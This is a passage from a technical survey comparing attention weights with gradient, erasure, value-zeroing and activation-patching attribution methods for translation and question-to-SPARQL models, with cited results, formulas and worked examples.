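An improvement in accuracy does not settle that question. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained the last-layer attention of four small transformers to match words that people had marked as reasons for a label. Average scores rose in only 6 to 8 of 14 tests, depending on the model. BERT's score rose by 14% on a test of recognising arguments about topics absent from training. Kamp and colleagues suggest that where scores did not rise, the model may already have been using the marked words, or the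 training may have steered it away from a shortcut that had worked well. An unchanged score therefore does not show whether the attention map is faithful.

Experiments outside language models for databases have measured plausibility and faithfulness separately, with different results. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained image classifiers so that their heatmaps covered the object in the picture, then removed pixels in order of importance on the heatmap. The classifiers' confidence fell faster than with a rival method, with 39% less area under the confidence curve, so the heatmaps had become more faithful as well as more plausible. But these heatmaps come from the gradient of the model's score for a class, so they are tied to the output in a way that attention weights are not.

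*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) reports a trade-off in explanations written by models that process images. After training on example explanations, a measure of how well the models' own explanations were grounded rose from 61.5% to 79.3%, but the explanations' sensitivity to changes in the relevant visual evidence fell from 75.1% to 65.7%.

For a query model, a direct test would compare two models trained on the same questions, one with supervised attention and one without. At the step that produces a predicate, researchers would remove the attention weight on the linked word and record how often the predicate changes. If it changed in 40% of cases in both models (an invented figure), even though the supervised model's attention map matched the human links far better, the training would have improved only the map. If it instead changed in 80% of cases in the supervised model,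 that model's output would depend more on the linked word's position. In a transformer, the test should also cover the unsupervised heads, since they may carry the same information.

Two common measures are less suitable because they remove words instead of weights. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability when researchers delete the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those words. Both can show that a map highlights the wrong words, but not whether the weights affected the prediction. Kamp and colleagues add that the fragments left after deletion are often ungrammatical and can make a model behave irregularly.

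An easier check is to look at the model's mistakes. When a supervised model picks the wrong column, its attention may fall on a word that fits that column, which would suggest that the weights and the choice are connected. If the attention map still shows the link that a person would have marked, the model has learned to produce the right link without using it to choose the column.

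## Attention compared with gradients, erasure and other attributions

An attention map covers a single stage of a translation model's computation, while most other attribution methods measure how much the probability of one output word depends on each input word. Comparisons from 2019 and 2020 mostly favoured those methods over attention, but *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) found attention among the best. No direct record exists of which words a model used, so each group judged the methods against a substitute, such as human word alignments or the model's own output, and much of the disagreement comes from their different choices of substitute.

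### Methods based on gradients

The length of the gradient shows how sensitive an output is to a word's vector, but not whether the word makes the output more or less likely. Ding and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the vector itself, which gives a score with a sign:

$$\psi_j = \frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial x_j} \cdot x_j$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of output token $y$, with the target prefix held fixed, and $x_j$ is the initial vector of input word $j$. Suppose two words have the vectors (2, 1) and (−1, 2) and the same gradient, (0.2, −0.1). The gradients have the same length, but the words' gradient-times-input scores are 0.3 and −0.4. In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, the English translation left out the German word "nur" ("only"). The size of its gradient still suggested a link to "should", but gradient times input gave it a large negative score.

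However, a gradient measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the probability of `dbo_location` is $\sigma(6.9a)$, where $a$ scales the vector of "Where" from zero ($a = 0$) to its normal length ($a = 1$). The probability is 0.999 with the word and 0.5 without it, but gradient times input at $a = 1$ is only 0.007 because the curve is almost flat there.

Smoothed gradients, or SmoothGrad, reduce this problem by averaging the score over $N$ copies of the input, each with some random noise $\varepsilon_n$ added to the word vectors:

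$$\bar{\psi}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi_j(x + \varepsilon_n)$$

Ding and colleagues used 30 copies. The result depends on the noise level, since too little noise adds no new information and too much makes the scores almost random.

Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial x_j}\bigg|_{x' + a(x - x')}\,da$$

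*Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2019) used a baseline of zero vectors and approximated the integral with 300 steps. In the example, the method gives "Where" a score of 0.499, its full effect on the probability. But it needs hundreds of gradient calculations per output word, and a different baseline can give different scores. The vectors along the path also don't correspond to real words, so the model may respond to them in ways that have little to do with the sentence.

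### Erasure, value zeroing and layer-by-layer tracing

As a formula, with $x_{\setminus j}$ for the input without word $j$ (or with zeros in place of its vector), the erasure score is:

$$p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus j})$$

Erasure works for any model but requires a separate run for each word. *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (2021) reports an average of 1.5 seconds per sentence pair on an ordinary processor, and 46.1 seconds for variants that delete or replace words in both sentences.

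Integrated gradients handle words that can stand in for each other better than erasure, which misses them. If "where" and "located" each add 6.9 inside the sigmoid, each gets an erasure score of about 0.001, but integrated gradients would give each 0.25.

Value zeroing removes less. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, set the value vector at one position to zero but left the queries and keys unchanged, so the attention weights in that layer stayed the same. They then compared the layer's output vector at position $i$ with and without the value vector of position $j$:

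$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\, \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The score is 0 if the vector keeps its direction and 2 if it reverses. In the invented row given earlier for the Carew Cross question, the end-of-sentence token had a weight of 0.60 but a tiny value vector. Zeroing that vector hardly changes the direction of the head's output, so the score is close to 0, whereas zeroing the value vector of "Where" almost reverses the output's direction. In a real layer, the residual connection would make both effects smaller.

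Value zeroing corrects one of the main faults of raw attention weights, but the change it measures is in an internal vector and may not affect the output word. It also scores positions, and each position's vector may contain information from several words. Mohebbi and colleagues tested it only on encoder models and acknowledged that nobody has a gold standard for what happens inside a model.

ALTI+ traces contributions through all the layers, from both the source sentence and the target prefix. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, built it on a technique called rollout, which describes each layer by a table of shares and multiplies the tables:

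$$C = C^{(L)}C^{(L-1)}\cdots C^{(1)}$$

Suppose a position in the second layer takes 60% of its content from the position of "located" and 40% from that of "where". If the first layer has already mixed 30% of "where" into the position of "located" and 10% of "located" into the position of "where", the total share of "where" is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54. This makes "where" the larger contributor, even though the second layer gives more weight to the position of "located".

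With ALTI+, Ferrando and colleagues confirmed that translation models use the end-of-sentence token to avoid taking in source information. They also found no source contribution when a model hallucinated, that is, produced text unrelated to the input. But multiplying shares treats every vector as a simple mixture of earlier ones, which is only approximately true of a neural network.

### Word alignments as the standard of truth

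Ding and colleagues compared gradients with attention in three kinds of translation model: a recurrent LSTM, a transformer and a convolutional model, which combines neighbouring words with learned filters. They judged both against human word alignments, using the alignment error rate. The table gives the rates for German to English, in per cent. Gradient size here is the average absolute value of the gradient's components.

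| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient size | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Gradient size, smoothed | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |
| Gradient times input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient times input, smoothed | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |

Smoothed gradient times input beat attention in all three models, and in the convolutional one it was slightly better than fast-align, at 28.4%. In the transformer, gradient times input without smoothing was far worse than attention. Averaging attention weights over noisy inputs usually made the alignments worse, so adding noise does not help by itself.

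The comparison put attention at somewhat of a disadvantage. For the transformer, Ding and colleagues averaged the heads of the last layer, and Chen and colleagues later showed that the layer and the choice of row matter a lot. After merging both translation directions, Ding and colleagues' best method had an error rate of 29.0% on German and English. Chen and colleagues' attention weights had a slightly lower error rate with the usual reading, and a much lower one when assigned to the word just fed in. The models differed, so the results are only roughly comparable, but the gap between gradients and well-chosen attention weights is evidently much smaller than it appears in the table.

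Ding and colleagues also tested the models' own translations, using links from an automatic aligner as the standard. The transformer's error rate was 50.2% with attention and 26.6% with smoothed gradient times input.

Xintong Li, Guanlin Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, again used word alignments as the standard. They tested erasure, which they called prediction difference, and a separate alignment model that needed training. Both gave much better alignments than attention. The alignments were good for output words that depended mostly on the source but much worse for those that depended mostly on the target prefix.

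They also found that alignment errors tended to accompany translation errors, and argued that misalignment leads to mistranslation. The association could have another cause, since a word that is difficult for the model may be both hard to align and badly translated.

Good word alignments do not show that an attribution method is faithful, and the same is true of attention. Ding and colleagues themselves advised against using word alignment to compare attribution methods, because people disagree about which words should be linked.

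### Damage to the translation

He et al. tested rankings of source words by measuring the loss of translation quality when words were altered. If a method ranks words well, altering its top-ranked words should lower the BLEU score more than altering others. They added up each source word's integrated gradients over all the output words and, for comparison, also ranked words by their highest cross-attention weight in the last layer. They altered up to five words per sentence by deleting them, replacing their vectors with zeros or substituting other words of the same grammatical category.

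Deleting words, substituting them and replacing them with zero vectors all did the most damage when integrated gradients chose the words. On Chinese to English with a transformer, altering five of these words lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than altering random words, and by about 1 point more than altering the words with the highest attention. The order was the same in a recurrent model and for five other translation directions. Integrated gradients also uses zero vectors as its baseline, so that alteration may favour the method, but deletion and substitution do not have this problem.

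He et al. also tried erasure, masking one word at a time and recording the drop in BLEU. This was better than integrated gradients at picking a single word, as expected, because the test measured the same thing. Integrated gradients did better for two or more words, probably because scoring words individually misses cases where one word can replace another.

In a separate test, annotators checked 500 sentences and marked 553 Chinese words that the model had left out or only partly translated. Such words should have low importance scores. When He and colleagues flagged the 15% of words ranked least important by each method, integrated gradients identified the marked words with an F1 score of 0.342, compared with 0.192 for erasure and 0.119 for attention.

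These results are good evidence that integrated gradients identify important source words better than attention does. They are less informative about an attention map, because He and colleagues combined the scores for all output words. "Cities" could be important for a query as a whole without being the word that led to `p:has_city`. Chinese words that corresponded to two or more English words received 68% more importance than expected from their number alone, partly because they affect more of the output.

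Punctuation can also receive high scores from gradients. In English-to-Japanese translation, punctuation's share of the total importance was 25% higher than its share of the words, which He and colleagues found counterintuitive. They suggest that punctuation marks off groups of words and so helps the model reorder them for Japanese. Something similar might explain some of the attention that falls on punctuation.

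### A substitute model trained on the top-ranked words

Jierui Li, Lemao Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, used the model's own output as the standard of truth. For every output word, they took the highest-ranked source word and the highest-ranked word of the target prefix. They then trained a small substitute model $Q$ to predict the original model's choice from these two words alone:

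$$\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{t} \log Q\left(f(c_t) \mid W_\phi(c_t);\, \theta\right)$$

Here $c_t$ is the full context at step $t$ (the source sentence and the prefix), $f(c_t)$ is the word the original model chooses, and $W_\phi(c_t)$ is the pair of words selected by attribution method $\phi$. If the method selects the words that matter, the substitute should predict well. Perplexity measures how well it predicts, with 1 for perfect predictions. A perplexity of 5 means the substitute is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.

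The table gives results for transformers translating into English, with alignment error rates (AER, in per cent) for comparison.

| Method | Perplexity, German | Perplexity, Chinese | Perplexity, French | AER, German | AER, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 5.4 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 34.1 | 32.7 |
| Gradient size | 15.1 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 48.1 | 49.3 |
| Attention | 17.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
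| Gradient times input | 197.4 | 263.5 | 163.7 | 73.5 | 79.2 |

Erasure was clearly the best method and gradient times input by far the worst. This is consistent with Ding and colleagues' results, because Jierui Li and colleagues did not smooth the gradients. On Chinese, attention matched human alignments better than gradient size did but was worse at predicting what the model would write. A method that looks more plausible may therefore be less faithful to the model.

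The test also covers output words that alignment leaves out because they have no counterpart in the source. In one sentence about flight delays, translated from Chinese, "as a result of" had no counterpart. Such words made up between 5% and 9% of the output words in the alignment tests. In a query, they would include `sep_dot` and `brack_close`.

A pair of input words and the output word they predict can also serve as a simple translation rule. In a smaller German-to-English dataset, about 22% of the distinct rules found by erasure occurred more than once, compared with 16% of those found by attention. A word-to-symbol mapping has to hold across contexts, so this result supports using erasure to look for one.

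One weakness of the test is that erasure and gradients start from the output word, so their selections can reveal that word. For example, if erasure picked the source sentence's full stop only when the model was about to write one, the substitute could learn the pattern even if the model had relied on something else. The model computes attention weights before it chooses the word, so they don't reveal it in this way. This difference cannot explain the whole result, because gradient times input also starts from the output word and came last.

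### The case for abandoning attention

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers used attention to explain models at all. They observed that most papers in the debate are about which input words were most relevant to a prediction. The intended user is usually a developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Gradient, erasure and related methods were designed for this purpose, and most of them cover the whole path from the input words to the output. Attention weights describe one point on that path, where the vectors may already mix information from several words.

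They also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as a standard could use them directly. They considered convenience a weak argument for attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra backward pass through the network. That is true of a plain gradient, but the gradient methods that worked best in translation need 30 or 300 passes.

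The argument is strong for a question such as "which word made `dbo_location` likely?" but weaker for questions about the model's internal workings. Bastings and Filippova agree that the role of attention is worth studying in its own right. They also accept that attention may help other users, and cite a study in which supervised attention helped people finish a task faster.

Defenders of attention can also point out that the rival methods often disagree with one another. Neely and colleagues found this in classifiers, and the translation results are just as uneven. In Ding and colleagues' table, smoothing alone moves gradient times input from the worst method for the transformer to joint best. A developer who switches from attention to gradients still has to choose among versions that may highlight different words, and there is no agreed way to tell which is right.

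Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some of these methods are unreliable. They also warn that erasure can leave an input unlike anything in the training data, which raises the same problem as Li and Janson's spoofing. Even perfect scores would only give each word a number, which cannot show how the words combined. Scores for the source words alone also don't measure how much the decoder relies on the target prefix, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà infer from the attention on the end-of-sentence token.

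Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, objected that after-the-fact attribution often measures local sensitivity rather than the effect of a change that a person would care about. Their alternative, Steerling-8B, is a language model trained on text with randomly masked tokens, so an input with a missing word resembles its training data. This directly addresses the problem of erasure producing inputs unlike the training data, but it doesn't help with existing models. Madsen and colleagues also have an interest in the comparison because they built Steerling-8B.

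### Attribution maps as hints for a student model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested eight attribution methods by giving their maps to another model. A trained translation model, the teacher, supplied a map for each pair of sentences. An untrained student model then learned to translate with the map built into its attention. The researchers reasoned that a better map should help the student more.

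The teachers were Marian-MT, a transformer with about 74 million parameters, and mBART, a multilingual one with 610 million. The students had the same design as Marian-MT and learned from 220,000 sentence pairs for each language pair. Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescaled the scores for each target word to run from 0 to 1, giving a map $E$. They combined it with the student's attention scores $A$ before the softmax, by adding, averaging, replacing or multiplying:

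$$\tilde{A} = A \odot E$$

Multiplying cell by cell, as shown here, worked best. The table gives BLEU scores for this version, with maps from Marian-MT in the student's encoder. The maps and scores refer to human translations in the first three columns and, in the last three, to the teacher's own translations, which Nourbakhsh and colleagues regard as the test of faithfulness.

| Map | German, human | French, human | Arabic, human | German, teacher | French, teacher | Arabic, teacher |
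|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 54.1 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Gradient times input, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
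| Gradient size | 33.8 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| Gradient times input | 33.7 | 37.6 | 54.1 | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 | 33.5 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values with those for a neutral input, and GradientSHAP averages gradients over random baselines. Attention and value zeroing helped the student most in every column, and GradientSHAP helped it least. Random and nearly diagonal maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 4 points, so not every extra input helped.

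With maps from mBART, value zeroing scored highest for all three languages, at 51.4, 63.0 and 74.4, compared with 39.0, 59.7 and 73.4 for attention. When the student added mBART's attention map instead of multiplying by it, the German score was 25.0, slightly below the 26.1 without a map. mBART puts most of its attention on the last source token, whichever word it is producing. Value zeroing assigns a low score to a token with a short value vector, which probably explains its advantage over attention.

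### What the student may have learned from the maps

The gains are very large for a hint about which source words matter, and one reason may be that the teacher had access to the complete target sentence when it produced the map. The student received this map at test time too. The number of columns with scores probably reveals the length of the translation. Each row of attention weights also depends on the preceding target words, so the map contains some information about the translation itself. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to rank the methods.

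But the ranking may also be distorted, because some methods may reveal more of the target sentence than others. Maps made from the teacher's translations have the same problem, since they also come from a finished sentence. The random and diagonal maps don't control for this because they contain no information about the target words. A better control would be a map made from GIZA++ links between the same two sentences. If it helped the student as much as attention did, the gain would show only that the student could use an alignment with the correct translation.

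A further reason for doubt is that the maps worked in the encoder's self-attention, which connects source words with other source words, whereas the maps connect source words with target words. A map value linking "Haus" to the third English word therefore altered the link between "Haus" and the third German word. In cross-attention, which does connect source words with target words, most maps lowered the students' scores. With multiplication, the French student scored 19.9 with the teacher's attention and 31.7 with integrated gradients, compared with 27.0 for no map. The order of the methods was thus partly reversed in cross-attention, where a map could serve as an explanation.

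Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that cross-attention failed because the student's translation soon diverged from the sentence the map described, whereas the encoder can use the whole map at once. This is plausible, but it means the student's encoder used the map as coded information about the target sentence, not as a list of the words the teacher had relied on.

The test may also favour maps that resemble attention, since the student inserts every map into an attention layer. Value zeroing, the other successful method, also depends on attention weights. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a separate transformer to reproduce each method's maps from the sentence pairs. Maps helped the student more when this transformer was better at recovering the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target word, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 across methods. They conclude that maps help a student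 when it can imitate them. A faithful map of a complicated decision might therefore score badly because it is hard to imitate.

The gradient methods were also at a disadvantage because Nourbakhsh and colleagues reduced each word's gradient scores to a length, which removes the sign that Ding and colleagues found useful, and did not use SmoothGrad, which had made the largest difference in transformers. Taking gradient times input at the encoder's last layer instead of at the word vectors raised the German score from 33.7 to 37.7, so how researchers apply a gradient method can matter as much as which one they choose.

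A fairer comparison would use tasks in which the correct attribution is known. Ding and colleagues recommended subject–verb agreement, where the form of the verb depends on a known noun. Pruthi and colleagues' copying and reversing tasks would also work, because each output symbol has one known source. Some of their models had learned to give that source almost no attention weight, but a good attribution method should still identify it. For a query model, researchers could write training questions in which a single word determines the predicate and check which methods give that word the highest score.

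## Testing the mapping by changing words and internal states

A model that maps "where" to `dbo_location` should stop producing that predicate when another word replaces "where", and should keep producing it when "where" appears in an unfamiliar sentence. Researchers can test both predictions without looking at attention weights, by changing the question and comparing the queries. To find which part of the model performs the mapping, they have to change the model's internals, for example by removing an attention head or copying an internal state from one question to another.

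### Replacing words and rewording questions

The Monument data contain at least one good pair of questions for a substitution test. "Where is Carew Cross ?" calls for `dbo_location`, while "What is Villa La Mauresque?", an example from Hirigoyen and colleagues, calls for `dbo_abstract`, a short description. If a model writes the right predicate for both "Where is Carew Cross ?" and "What is Carew Cross ?", it must be using the first word, because the questions are otherwise identical. The two published queries use different variable names, `?x` and `?a`, so a tester should supply the same target prefix in both runs. Otherwise the model could infer the predicate from the variable name.

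Passing this test would be modest evidence, because the model may have learned a separate response for each complete question form. A stricter test is to use "where" in a question that matches no template, such as "Can you tell me where Carew Cross is?"

Hirigoyen and colleagues kept the templates and changed what fills their slots. For each dataset, they wrote 250 questions about things absent from the training data. On Monument, a transformer's BLEU score fell from 95.9 to 60.2. The score stayed that high because the template fixes most of a query. The models filled the slots with whichever element they had seen most often in that context.

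A copying mechanism raised the score on the unseen monuments to 100. It lets the decoder copy a symbol from the question, with a probability that depends partly on the attention weight at that symbol. A large weight therefore directly makes that symbol more likely to be output, unlike in an ordinary translation model. But the questions had to contain the symbols already, as in "what is the `dbo:FormulaOneRacer` whose `dbp:relatives` is `dbr:Ralf_Schumacher`". A separate program had replaced the English words with these symbols, so the model did not need a word-to-symbol mapping for those words.

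These models score high on template questions but much lower when the questions are reworded. Diallo, Reyd and Zouaq (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Neural SPARQL Query Generation from Natural Language Questions*, trained models on the template questions in the LC-QuAD benchmark and tested them on versions that people had rewritten. For example, "how many movies are there whose director is Stanley Kubrick?" became "how many movies did Stanley Kubrick direct ?". The F1 score of T5, a transformer pre-trained on a large amount of text, fell from 93% to 33% on average. The score of a convolutional model with copying fell from 72% to 17.5%.

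Each question in this test came with the symbols its query needed and their English labels, so the models did not have to remember which symbol goes with "director". On the first version of LC-QuAD, 53% of T5's errors were in SPARQL keywords and 47% in the names of entities and predicates. The drop therefore reflects trouble with query structure as well as predicate choice.

T5 also failed on most rewritten versions of its own training questions, with F1 scores of 36% and 24% on the two benchmarks, even though its training data had included the correct query for each one, paired with the template wording. When Diallo, Reyd and Zouaq trained it on rewritten questions, it scored 73% and 75% on new ones. T5 can evidently learn to handle natural wording, but what it learned from templates mostly did not transfer to that wording.

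### Holding out combinations in training

A researcher who controls the training data can decide exactly which contexts a word appears in. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, generated English sentences from a grammar and paired them with logical forms. "A cat smiled" becomes:

```
cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)
```

The numbers refer to word positions, and the formula describes a smiling event with a cat as the one who smiles. The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps. For instance, the word "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, and the test sentences use it as an object. There are 21 such gaps, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

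Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of LSTM from scratch, each with about 10 million parameters. The models got 96% to 99% right on new sentences like those in training, but 16% to 35% on the held-out combinations. The next table gives the percentage of correct formulas for five of the gaps, after either 1 or 100 training examples of the word in question. The LSTM in the table reads the sentence in one direction.

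| Training | Test | Transformer, 1 | Transformer, 100 | LSTM, 1 | LSTM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun as subject | Same noun as object | 31 | 86 | 18 | 91 |
| Noun as object | Same noun as subject | 87 | 86 | 51 | 97 |
| Noun on its own | Same noun as subject | 17 | 83 | 3 | 0 |
| Verb in the active | Same verb in the passive | 99 | 99 | 48 | 100 |
| "The cake on the plate" as object | Such phrases as subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

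The nouns seen on their own are the closest thing here to dictionary entries, because training pairs a single word, such as "shark", directly with its symbol. The test then uses the word in sentences such as "A shark examined the child". With one example the transformer was right 17% of the time, and the LSTM failed even with 100 examples. A model can therefore be trained directly on a word and its symbol and still fail to use the pair in a sentence.

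Some of the LSTM's errors are the kind that a test of the mapping should detect. For "A balloon was blessed", one model wrote `inflate.theme` where the formula needed `bless.theme`, and got everything else right. An association between "balloon" and "inflate" probably didn't cause this error, because the models had learned only from randomly generated sentences, and the grammar was no more likely to pair "inflate" with balloons than with other objects.

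Other errors have nothing to do with the mapping. COGS counts a formula as correct only if it matches exactly, so a transformer that wrote the right predicate and name for "Paula packed" but left off the final bracket was marked wrong. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that three incidental details of the benchmark's output format strongly affect the scores. Phrases such as "the cake on the plate" also test sentence structure more than vocabulary. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) sharply distinguishes these from cases that involve only a word in a new role, which it describes as filling fixed templates. The cases with a word in a new role are the relevant ones for a claim about "where" and `dbo_location`, and it would make sense to score the predicate separately from the rest of the query.

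Scores on the held-out combinations also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points among models that differed only in their random starting point. The same models scored nearly identically on the ordinary test. A single trained model is therefore not enough to show whether an architecture learns such mappings.

*Semantic Parsing for Conversational Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reports a clear failure on a similar test with SPARQL. It held out queries that combine two different relations with "or", such as one for watercourses that are either near Bremen or tributaries of the Ob. In training, both halves of such queries had used the same relation. The models often got the structure of the held-out queries right but repeated one relation in both halves, as in training, even though the question contained the words for the other relation.

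### Where language models stand

Larger models with more training also fail some of these tests, at least in the results from 2025. *Assessing the Generalization Capabilities of Neural Machine Translation Models* (Reyd and Zouaq, 2023) established a way to split LC-QuAD 2.0 so that no template occurs in both training and test data. *FRASE* (Diallo and Zouaq, 2025) used this split on Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, after further training to write SPARQL. The BLEU score was 86 on the ordinary split and 73 on the unseen templates. But 41% of queries returned the right answer on the unseen templates, slightly more than the 37% on the ordinary split.

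Diallo and Zouaq suggest that the model wrote shorter queries than it should have, which lowered BLEU but left fewer chances for mistakes. The correct queries in the test set averaged 36 words, compared with 16 in training. But the two test sets contain different questions, and the new one has only six templates, so those templates may have been easier in other ways. We can't tell from these figures whether Phi-4 applied its mappings to new sentence patterns.

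Their test with rewritten questions is a better comparison, because the correct queries stay the same. In that test, Phi-4's accuracy fell from 37% to 21% in one of the paper's tables and to 14% in another. Diallo and Zouaq also added descriptions of the event in each question and the role of each phrase, which raised accuracy on the unseen templates from 41% to 52%. But they chose the event descriptions by looking up the relations in the correct query, so part of the gain may come from hints about the answer.

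Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, checked that the training data contained every part a test question needs. A model might see these two questions with their queries:

- "Who is the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama?"
- "Who is the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson?"

It then has to combine them to find a parent of Malia Obama who is also married to Marian Shields Robinson's child. The predicates for "spouse", "child" and "parent" are all in the examples. Schmidt and colleagues made three datasets, in which the training examples may cover up to 75%, 50% or 25% of the links in the final query pattern. The language models' F1 scores were 0.45, 0.26 and 0.09, respectively.

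In another version, the prompt contained all the parts and their queries, but the models still scored at most 0.57 on the easiest dataset. Since the prompt showed which predicate goes with "spouse", much of the difficulty must come from combining the parts. So a low score on a test of new combinations is weak evidence that a model lacks a particular word-to-symbol mapping.

These scores date from July 2025 and may well understate what current models can do. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (August 2026) still describes large language models as unreliable with new combinations of familiar parts, but it mentions this as general background and reports no new measurement of it. The paper examines which distinctions a learner has to ignore to get each COGS case right. For example, to understand "hedgehog" as an object, a learner has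 to treat a noun in the object position like a noun in the subject position.

### Removing attention heads

A model that passes the behavioural tests has the mapping somewhere, but the tests don't show whether a particular attention head is involved. The crudest way to check is to set the head's output to zero and measure how much the model's performance drops. According to the review by Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues (2019) did this for each of BERT's 144 heads and found that removing any one of them usually made little difference. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the head normally produces, so later researchers have replaced the output with its average over a dataset.

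Voita and colleagues (2019) added a switch to each head and trained the model to turn heads off, with a penalty for every head still in use. This is much faster than testing hundreds of combinations. But the rest of the model can adjust as heads are removed, so the remaining heads may have taken over functions the removed heads used to perform.

Kadem and Zheng report that in Michel and colleagues' study, removing some of the heads with the highest average attention weights had almost no effect on the model, while some less conspicuous heads were essential. Every head's weights add up to 1 at each step, so "highest" presumably refers to heads that concentrate their weight on a few positions. If so, a sharp, sensible-looking map is a poor guide to which head to study. Some heads with sharp maps are important, however, as were the token alignment heads that Liu, Han and colleagues removed.

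When an attention head is removed from a query model, which predicates change matters more than how much performance drops. A head that the model needs for every predicate may only pass on the general topic of the question. If removing a head changed `dbo_location` but left other predicates intact, that would be better evidence that the head carries information about location.

### More attention without better predictions

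Removing an attention head changes both which tokens the model attends to and what information it gets from them. In their July 2026 experiments, Dangal and Shakya changed only the attention scores. Raising the weight on function words by 16% to 24% did not reliably improve predictions. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, predictions got worse by as much as 5 percentage points on the measure used, but this result comes from only two runs.

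Dangal and Shakya rightly checked that the weights had changed before they interpreted the lack of improvement. However, they checked this only for tokens five positions back, while many of the predictions they examined depended on tokens 40 to 90 positions back. At those distances, the first token or some other sink might have absorbed the change.

In a separate experiment, they picked a word for the model to predict, replaced all the prepositions within a set distance before it with line breaks, and recorded how much the word's probability fell. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen content words. At a distance of 35 tokens, replacing prepositions lowered the probability in OPT-1.3B by 0.088, and replacing content words lowered it by 0.067. Replacing prepositions lowered the probability more than the control did at 16 of 21 distances in this model, but at none in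 LLaMA-3.2-1B.

The first figure is meaningful only in comparison with the control, because replacing almost any words will hurt a prediction. At least for prepositions in OPT-1.3B, the result fits the researchers' conclusion that function words matter because of what their vectors contain. Testing that directly requires changing the vectors.

### Copying a state from one question to another

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. Dangal and Shakya recommend this method over average attention weights for finding causes. They also cite Meng and colleagues, who traced factual knowledge in GPT models mainly to the layers that process each position separately, not to attention heads.

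Take the questions "Where is Carew Cross located ?" and "When was Carew Cross built ?", and suppose that the second calls for `dbo_yearOfConstruction`. Both have six tokens, so each position has a counterpart. Both also have two words that could determine the predicate, which is the ambiguity that template data leave open. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on the "When" question and store its vector for every position.
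2. Run the model on the "Where" question, with the target prefix fixed at `select var_x where brack_open dbr_Carew_Cross`, and record the probabilities of the two predicates.
3. Repeat this run, but replace the vector at one position with the stored vector from the same position in the "When" question.
4. Record the two probabilities again, then restore the original vector and move on to the next position.

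The prefix is the same in every run, so it cannot cause any difference. A convenient measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D = \log\frac{p(\text{location})}{p(\text{year})}$$

The effect of replacing position $j$ is then the share of the distance between the two questions that the replacement covers:

$$E_j = \frac{D_{\text{where}} - D_j}{D_{\text{where}} - D_{\text{when}}}$$

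An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model favours the year predicate as strongly as it does for the "When" question. All the numbers in the following table are invented, including the attention weights, which are for the unchanged "Where" run.

| Vector replaced | Attention weight | p(location) | p(year) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
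| Where ← When | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| is ← was | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| Carew ← Carew | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Cross ← Cross | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| located ← built | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
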